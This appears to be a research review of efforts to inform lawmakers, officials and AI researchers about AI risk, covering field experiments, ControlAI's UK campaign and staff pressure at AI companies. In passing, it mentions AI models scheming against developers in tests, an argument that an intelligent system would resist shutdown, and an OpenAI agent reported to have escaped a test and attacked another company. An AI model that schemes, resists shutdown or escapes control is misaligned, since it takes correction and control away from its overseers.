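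Those percentages are relative to the control group. If 5% of offices had responded to the plain message, a 34% increase would bring the rate to 6.7%. The experiment measured whether offices engaged with information, and they did so slightly more often than with an introduction to a think tank. This engagement doesn't show that any votes would change, since an aide may have opened the fact sheet and forgotten it, and a legislator may attend a webinar to collect arguments against regulation.

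Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more than offices in part-time ones. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI law also engaged more, which suggests that information is most welcome when a subject is new.

A similar trial on child abuse and neglect shows more clearly how few emails recipients read. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed 6,509 state legislators about harmful childhood experiences and their effects on mental health. When the first email mentioned what these experiences cost the legislator's own state, 22.8% of recipients viewed it, compared with 14.8% when it gave state figures without costs and 18.5% when it gave only national figures. Mentioning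 costs did not lead more offices to click the link to the policy brief or ask for a consultation. The researchers assigned whole states to each version, and the gap in views was not statistically significant once they allowed for differences between states.

The cost figures attracted Democrats but not Republicans, even though Republican legislators had been especially likely to call economic evidence important in an earlier survey. What legislators say they want from a briefing may be a poor guide to what they will read. AI did not divide the parties in this way in 2021, but it might now. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, based partly on a survey of 129 state legislators, describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and asks whether that will last. If it doesn't, the two parties may no longer respond as evenly as the Schiffs found.

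Emails can also affect what legislators say in public. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) found that state legislators who received research fact sheets wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research. Posting takes more effort than a click, but still very little.

### Mayors and city departments

Experiments with mayors are a better test of whether information changes policy, because a mayor who hears the evidence can often act on it alone. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil, where directly elected mayors have wide powers over local policy.

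In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own town. They could then spend part of an experimental budget to see the results of a real study, and on average they gave up the equivalent of about $36. After reading the result, the average official moved nearly a third of the way from their own estimate towards the study's. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though less than statistical theory would recommend. About a quarter did not change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that, on average, officials discounted results they disliked.

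The second experiment measured the effect on policy. At a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers and left 937 uninvited. An instructor showed an example letter, described trials in which such letters had increased payment, and handed out a printed summary. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending reminders, and attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

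The 10.3-point estimate is for mayors who attended the briefing. Only 37.9% of those invited did, and they may already have been keener on raising revenue, so comparing them with all the other mayors could have biased the result. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. The estimate implies a gap of roughly four points between the two full groups. Although this is some of the best evidence that a briefing can change policy, the standard error of 5.3 points gives a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21, so the result is also consistent with almost no effect.

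Two further findings make a real effect more likely. Tax officials in the invited towns also held more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the mayors had probably passed the information on. The session did not increase the use of discounts for prompt payment, another way of collecting more tax. If it had merely reminded mayors that they needed money, the use of discounts might have risen too.

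Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters because they were cheap, simple and not obviously controversial. Mayors also wanted the revenue. ControlAI and similar groups, which brief lawmakers on the risk of extinction from AI, ask for something much harder, because restrictions on AI development would cost powerful companies money and the benefit would be that a disaster did not happen.

Governments often fail to adopt even cheap policies backed by good evidence. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 67 departments in 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019. Most tested small changes to letters or emails, for example to get more residents to take up a service. The cities had taken part in the research, so nobody had to persuade them to consider the results. By 2021 they had adopted the tested change in only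 27% of cases.

Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement, only slightly more than the 25% they adopted of those that had made no difference or made things worse. Experts had predicted that cities would adopt 47% of the successful changes. With only 73 trials, the study could have missed a moderate effect of good evidence, but the type of change had an effect large enough to detect even in this small sample. Cities kept the new version 67% of the time when a trial altered a letter they already sent, but only 12% of the time when it introduced a new letter.

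Cost doesn't seem to explain the difference, because DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022), in an earlier version of the study, found the same pattern for electronic messages that cost nothing to send. They attribute the pattern to inertia, because somebody has to remember to send a new letter every year, while a revised one goes out with the usual mailing. If the same holds for AI, officials will find it easier to add a question about dangerous capabilities to a form that companies already fill in than to create a new inspection. This would favour incremental legislation, provided an earlier law has created the form.

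### Researchers and lobbyists in the legislature

Legislators face more competing demands than a tax office does, and a single briefing may not hold their attention for long. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a more sustained approach on 96 congressional offices in 2019. Programme staff asked aides in a randomly chosen group of offices what they needed to know about child and family policy. The staff then assembled researchers with the right expertise, trained them to work with Congress and arranged meetings. The other offices received publicly available research materials.

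Over the next six months, about 23% more of the assisted offices introduced a bill that contained research language, and about 21% fewer introduced one without it. The two groups were equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, so the programme seems to have changed how offices wrote their bills without making them write more. Aides in the assisted offices also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for choosing policies or defending positions they already held. Only one of the three ratings rose, and not by much, so the increase could be due to chance.

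The result for bills is more impressive, but it concerns wording. The researchers counted a call for further study as research language, so a bill that commissioned a report on AI risk would count as a success even if its sponsor wanted the report as a reason to delay regulation. Crowley and Scott (2023) argue in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* that wording matters. They found that over 30 years, federal bills on behavioural health were more than three times as likely to become law if they explicitly cited scientific evidence. But sponsors with experienced staff may be better at both citing research and passing bills, so adding citations to a weak bill might not improve its chances.

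Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report the most discouraging results in *The Limits of Lobbying*. Between 2016 and 2018, they ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, one in the South and one in the North. The researchers randomly chose which legislators would receive detailed information about each bill or budget item that the lobbyists already planned to promote. In the South, they recorded whether legislators cosponsored the bills. In the North, they recorded whether legislators tweeted support, because budget items could not be cosponsored.

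| Subject and year | Who informed legislators | Support without the information | Support with it | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Volunteer advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Legislative staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| College funding, 2016 | College lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
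| College funding, 2017 | College lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Student aid, 2018 | Head of a trade association, by email | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The fourth experiment provides little evidence, because nobody in either group tweeted, but the other three are precise enough to make a gain of even five points unlikely. Poor access does not explain the failure on the veterans' bills, because the advocate, a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, knew many members and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

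A staffer who worked for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave other members the same information, and their support was ten points higher than in the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an advocate. Their data support this only weakly, because the staffer had by chance received two unusually popular bills. Adjusting for that reduces the difference to four points, which is not statistically significant. An experiment in the same legislature a year earlier gives the idea more support. A staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points, an increase of 60%. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the staffer briefed about 75 legislators in person on behalf of a caucus.

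Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. In one, telephone calls from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have done. In the other, lobbyists who took a legislator's aide to dinner gained public support for a budget item, but those who met the aide in the capitol building did not. This difference was probably not due to the accuracy of the lobbyists' information.

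### Why the results differ

A briefing seems to have the best chance when it concerns a cheap policy that few people oppose and the listener has the power to adopt it. Brazilian mayors could order a reminder letter and collect the extra tax. A state legislator who cosponsors a bill is one legislator among many, and may annoy somebody by doing it. One of the veterans' bills would have encouraged employers to give veterans paid leave on Veterans Day, and business groups opposed it. Another would have reduced the state's income tax revenue. But no experiment has varied the cost of a single policy or how many people oppose it. The mayors and legislators were in different countries, held different jobs and were briefed on different subjects, and any of these differences might explain the gap in results.

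A continuing relationship may also help, because an aide who knows a researcher can ask follow-up questions while drafting a bill. The congressional programme worked this way, and it changed what offices wrote. The cities in DellaVigna's study adopted 33% of the tested changes if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% if that person had left, though this difference could be due to chance. But the veterans' advocate had many such relationships and made no progress, perhaps because legislators already knew what he would say. Advice from someone whose job is to promote a cause is less informative than advice from someone who might have opposed it.

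Timing is another possible explanation. Camp's lobbyists got involved after others had largely settled the content of the bills, and the researchers suggest that lobbying may matter more earlier, while people are still deciding what a bill should contain or whether a committee should take it up. The congressional researchers did get involved early. This is a reason for AI safety advocates to offer help with drafting before a bill is introduced, and to expect little from a mass email just before the vote.

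These experiments are mildly reassuring about backlash. Three of the four lobbying estimates were slightly negative, but all were small enough to be noise, and legislators usually just ignored a poor briefing. None of the experiments tested whether successful briefings would cause opponents to organise. No industry had much reason to fight reminder letters, but AI companies and their investors have a lot of money at stake in AI law. Informing one legislator may be harmless even if informing a majority would start an expensive fight.

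### Conversations and readings for AI researchers

Advocates have also tried to inform people who build AI. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading conferences. *Predicting Research Interest in AI Alignment* describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. One argument was that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting it down, since it could not pursue its goals afterwards. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

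Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative Analysis of Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*, report that Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months after their interviews. Of those who answered, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are large effects for an hour's conversation, but they are self-reported, and people may exaggerate a little to please an interviewer they liked. A "lasting effect" also doesn't necessarily mean more concern. During the interviews, 24 of 58 researchers said they had changed their minds about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so.

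The interviews are now mostly of historical interest. They took place before ChatGPT, when many researchers doubted that anyone alive would see human-level AI, and 22% of the interviewees thought humanity would never develop it. Some interviews consisted largely of persuading a sceptic that the subject was worth discussing, which few AI researchers would need today.

A later experiment had a comparison group and found a much smaller effect. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer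 scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was the control, an ordinary news article that did not discuss extinction or human-level AI.

Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly outperform the news article. One respondent dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people, about 22 for each text, reached the last third of the survey, too few to detect a modest effect. Before reading anything, 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left limited room for agreement to rise on that important point.

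Field still thinks that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Respondents who knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation) were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was weak, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's experiment tested the theory more directly by giving people a text to read, and it found no clear change in their views. The text took less than five minutes to read, however, which may have been too short to have much effect. The interviews were longer and let researchers raise their own objections. That may be why so many reported an effect, but the lack of a control group could also explain it.

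### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a 2026 public talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions afterward.

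About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges instead of naming a number, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order of size. When that answer moves from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, the median jumps by 20 points, and in principle one person changing their answer can cause this. Overall, 61% of people chose the same range both times, 33% moved up and 7% moved down.

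Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one, for an average increase of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average increase was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Those two may have found Kestin's counterarguments persuasive, but two people are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

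The audience was also self-selected. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already, or at least curious, so the results may not apply to anyone else. Before Soares's talk, the audience's median estimate was 50%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey had answered 5% to a similar question. The audience was also already 93% in agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence.

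The survey had no control group either, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without the talk. People who answer the same question twice in an evening can guess what the organisers hope to see, especially when one of the organisers is the speaker. Others may have left early because they were unconvinced, and 40 people completed only the first survey. Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times as likely if upward moves were more common than downward ones as if the two were equally common. The rise is therefore very unlikely to have been random, but it could have come from social pressure rather than Soares's arguments. If an event like this had more applicants than seats, the organisers could draw lots for the seats and also survey the people who missed out. A follow-up survey six months later would help even more, because some of the change may have faded soon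 afterwards.

### Staff at frontier companies

None of these studies focused on employees of frontier AI companies, whose beliefs may matter more than those of any other audience. Only about 16% of Field's respondents worked in industry. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 gave company staff information about AI risk and measured the result. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, acknowledged a similar gap and recommended separate studies of the researchers who develop frontier systems.

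The closest substitute is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on 25 long interviews with researchers at frontier companies and universities. The interviews covered AI systems that could take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement, but did not test any message. Researchers at the companies said they discussed this regularly with colleagues and that their superiors encouraged them to. Academics were much more sceptical. Both groups saw automated AI research as a serious risk because it would make other dangers arrive sooner. But they doubted that red lines, meaning limits that developers must not cross, would work, and preferred rules that require companies to disclose what they are doing.

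If those interviews are typical, company staff already know the basic arguments, and explaining them again will probably achieve little. In the Harvard audience, too, people who knew the subject well hardly changed their views. Employees might respond more to facts they can't easily find out, such as how many of their colleagues would support a slower pace or what a rival company would do if theirs slowed down. An experimenter could test this by showing a random half of a company's researchers the results of an anonymous staff survey, but would need the company's permission.

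## The record of briefing lawmakers and advising governments on AI risk

Most of the briefings in those experiments were short. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI that could outperform people at all mental work), has run a much longer campaign in the British Parliament. The campaign is the best-documented attempt to warn lawmakers about extinction from AI, although most of the documentation comes from ControlAI or its allies.

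### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff first write specific policies to stop companies from building superintelligence or the technologies that lead to it. They then try to brief everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public position.

Andrea Miotti (2026), the group's founder, argues that an international ban would take money and diplomatic effort, which governments won't devote to a danger they have barely heard of. Once enough governments understand the danger, Miotti expects them to pass national bans and then agree on inspections and sanctions like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

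ControlAI's plan is to send a lawmaker a cold email, give a briefing, and then seek a signature on its campaign statement, a public remark, and finally some action in Parliament, such as a debate or a bill. ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and had about three advisers working there. Its website also helps members of the public write to their representatives, and by early 2026 they had sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers.

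### What happens in a briefing

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes the 45-minute meetings that she and usually one colleague hold with lawmakers. She hands over a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and points out that its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She does this instead of opening with her own claim that AI could kill everyone, because a lawmaker has no reason to believe a stranger about that.

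Next she explains why those people are worried. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI system on data and can't fully explain the result. She describes tests in which AI models schemed against their developers. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must be shown to be safe by their makers before anyone uses them. She brings polls and newspaper articles as evidence that voters care about the subject.

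She ends by asking for a signature. The campaign statement mentions extinction, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but it does not mention a ban. The Labour Party made the promise in its 2024 manifesto, as the House of Lords Library noted in a briefing for peers, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to carry out the party's own policy.

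García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met had done little with AI beyond asking a chatbot for help with simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. A parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop its AI if it became too dangerous. Most MPs have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in these offices had time to look into such claims. Parliamentarians were polite whatever they thought of the briefing, so she learned to judge it by what they did next, such as signing the statement or introducing her to a colleague.

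Several MPs and staffers had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. By February 2026, she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. She recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten signatures were the hardest because early supporters took a bigger risk. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began to introduce her to their colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange.

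She had expected Conservative and Labour members to respond differently, but a background in computing or an interest in environmental problems mattered more than party. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" she began suggesting next steps much earlier in the conversation.

Her reports are candid, but she is an advocate describing her own work. She also met only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, so those who thought the subject absurd may have stayed away. The veterans' advocate in the American lobbying experiments got plenty of meetings, and only a comparison with other legislators showed that the meetings had no detectable effect.

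### How fast the signatures came

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters among UK lawmakers, with 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses and included about 7% of MPs. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) put the total at more than 125 in July, when Luciana Berger, a former MP now in the Lords, was leading the campaign.

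The May figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They report that 48.5% of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. At that rate, about 160 meetings would have produced fewer than 80 signatures, so dozens of supporters probably signed without a briefing. Support may have been spreading by itself, as ControlAI hoped, but some of these supporters may know little about superintelligence except that a trusted colleague was worried about it.

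The comparison is not independent. Both authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. By their figures, ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 per full-time advocate. The table shows the same calculation for four of the other campaigns.

| Campaign | Sign-ups | Period | Per year | Per advocate per year |
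|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Results UK (a citizens' lobbying charity) | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

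ControlAI was fast, but not clearly the most efficient, since its figure per advocate falls within Zero Hour's range. The comparison counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began in September, which would lower ControlAI's rate to about 75 a year, or 25 per advocate.

The campaigns also asked for different things. Zero Hour wanted support for a particular bill, while the Big Ask counted signatures on an early day motion, which commits an MP to almost nothing. Another of the eight, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months with an online form. ControlAI had a harder start than the climate and European campaigns, because every politician knew their subjects, while very few had heard of superintelligence in 2024. But the comparison covers well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so it gives little idea of how often such efforts fail.

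Signatures are also a poor guide to who gets a law passed. Results UK has spent 40 years building relationships in Parliament, but the clearest political successes in the table are the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, which many voters supported. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began. When the People's Pledge started, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI has made its best progress with lawmakers themselves, and it estimates that constituents' emails have added only five to ten signatures.

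### From signature to bill

Some supporters soon went beyond signing and raised the issue in Parliament. In a January 2026 debate, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes the official record. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Others were not persuaded. In February, the co-founder of an association of small AI businesses told the House that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and asked how such businesses could win government contracts (Parallel Parliament).

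Labour still hadn't introduced the law it had promised. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs in December 2025 that she was considering action in specific areas, not one comprehensive bill. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the group's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties backed it. Sobel later wrote in PoliticsHome that the House of Lords should take up this "kill switch" in the autumn.

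His next proposal, introduced on 8 September 2026, went much further. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by escaping or overpowering human authority. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would also restrict the work that leads to such systems, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

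Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Their letter was a larger commitment than the campaign statement, because it endorsed a specific ban. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government considered the bill the wrong approach.

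That opposition will probably stop Sobel's bill from becoming law. It is a private member's bill, which is a bill from an MP who is not a minister. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and leaves only some Fridays for such bills. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law, but bills introduced that way queue behind those of MPs who won places in a ballot. When debating time runs out, the clerk reads the remaining titles, and any MP can block a bill by shouting "Object". On one Friday in July 2025, MPs blocked bills on car park safety, animal shelters and the green belt this way (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

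The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber, which implies that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill on 13 November. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness, and this one did attract press coverage and the 70 signatures.

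The campaign seems to have provoked little hostility so far. García Martínez kept emailing people who hadn't replied, and says that nobody got angry and some thanked her. But neither the statement nor the bill has burdened any AI company, so the industry has had little reason to organise against ControlAI in Britain.

### Experts inside the British government

Britain's AI Security Institute is an example of what people can do from inside government. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote an essay in the Financial Times arguing for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". Two months later the government chose him to lead a taskforce on the most capable models. The taskforce became the institute that November, and its senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The minister for AI told Parliament that it now has more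 than 100 technical specialists (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

These specialists can test models and report directly to ministers, which a campaigner can't do. But they depend on the companies' cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said the gaps in British law included the lack of a legal right of access to models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI. Sobel's amendment was meant to create that power.

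On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models. They warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

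Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails he wants: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good purposes. They do not include a ban on superintelligence.

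When an MP asked what lay behind this, Burnham credited the institute, the heads of AI companies and other national leaders, but no campaign group, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also praised Rishi Sunak, a Conservative predecessor, for founding the institute. The episode is better evidence for the inside route than signatures are, because a prime minister changed his position in public and named the officials whose advice he had taken. However, he received this advice a few days after a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which he thought AI had probably assisted, and he might have been less receptive a month earlier.

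AI companies also have good access to ministers. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. By Torchbearer's count, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and ControlAI mostly approached MPs and peers outside the government, so the count does not prove undue influence. But ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, and they hear from the industry far more often than from its critics.

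### Advisers and fellows in Washington

In the United States, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid to set up a technology research centre at Georgetown University in 2019. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, a large research organisation. Ben Buchanan, another member of the centre, became the White House's special adviser on AI.

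Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial production, to demand information from AI companies. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft these requirements and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year.

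President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports routine, but had not finished it. The Trump administration kept the American institute for testing AI, which the Biden administration had set up at about the same time as the order, but renamed it and changed its priorities.

Fellowships place people at a lower level. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022 with funding from Open Philanthropy, pays people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in such posts. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away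 from rules on discrimination and other present harms. They also suspected that licences for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competitors, and noted that Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Horizon says that it has no policy agenda and that the offices where fellows work direct what they do. This answers the charge that donors give the fellows orders, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that donors can influence policy by choosing which kinds of expertise to pay for. Congress also accepts help from funders with more obvious interests. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows there.

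The suspicion extended to other safety advocates in government. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the new American AI institute, were threatening to resign. They objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, because of his links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that Open Philanthropy came from. Christiano got the job a month later, and Horizon continued to place fellows.

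The criticism therefore embarrassed the advocates but did not clearly set back their cause, so it may not have been a backlash in the strict sense. It did show that advocates can make enemies even without confrontation, in this case because one wealthy donor funded many of the advisers and most people in Washington had not known it. Leicht's warning that opponents could blame the whole field for one group's mistake applies as much to a shared donor as to a protester. Horizon could reduce that risk by finding more donors, and advisers could reduce it by disclosing who pays them before a reporter does.

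### What would have happened anyway

ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill, so Parliament would almost certainly not have received it in this form without the group. Lord Hunt's debate probably owed a good deal to ControlAI too. The rest is harder to attribute. Lord Fairfax's question, for example, cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two members of PauseAI for help preparing it (Parallel Parliament (2025)), so ControlAI was not the only group prompting debates.

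Events also made the subject harder to ignore. García Martínez believes that sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress helped her campaign. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. MPs would have noticed the incident without a briefing, but those who had already heard ControlAI's arguments may have taken it more seriously.

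Burnham's case is equally uncertain. The letter from 70 lawmakers asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, and he is now seeking one, though one milder than a ban. But he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, so the lawmakers may have asked for something he already intended to do. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, but before Burnham took over.

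The Biden administration might also have acted in 2023 without the advocates, given the alarm over ChatGPT. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain had given the president more to worry about. Safety advocates probably affected what the order required more than whether Biden signed one. In the experiment with congressional offices, researchers likewise changed the wording of bills without increasing their number.

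ControlAI could better measure the effect of its briefings in countries where it is just starting. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. If ControlAI invited lawmakers in a random order, it could compare those it had briefed with those it had not yet invited. Briefed lawmakers would talk to their colleagues, though, so the measured effect would probably be smaller than the real one.

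## Cases of staff pressure inside AI companies

Unlike outside campaigners, employees of a frontier AI company can talk to its executives without asking for a meeting, and they can refuse to do the work. Since 2018, staff at AI companies have opposed military contracts, a political donation and the pace of research, and their employers have sometimes given way. But at OpenAI in 2023, staff used their power to defeat a board that had dismissed the chief executive.

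### Where staff get leverage and what limits it

Staff have leverage mainly because few people know how to improve the best AI models, and rival companies compete to hire them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers. The most sought-after researchers also negotiate favourable vesting schedules, which determine when the shares in their pay become theirs, so leaving may cost them less than it costs their colleagues.

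Staff also know things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model behaves in tests, so reporters take them seriously. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). But people can also discount a warning because it comes from someone at an AI company. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly because claims about AI's dangers "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

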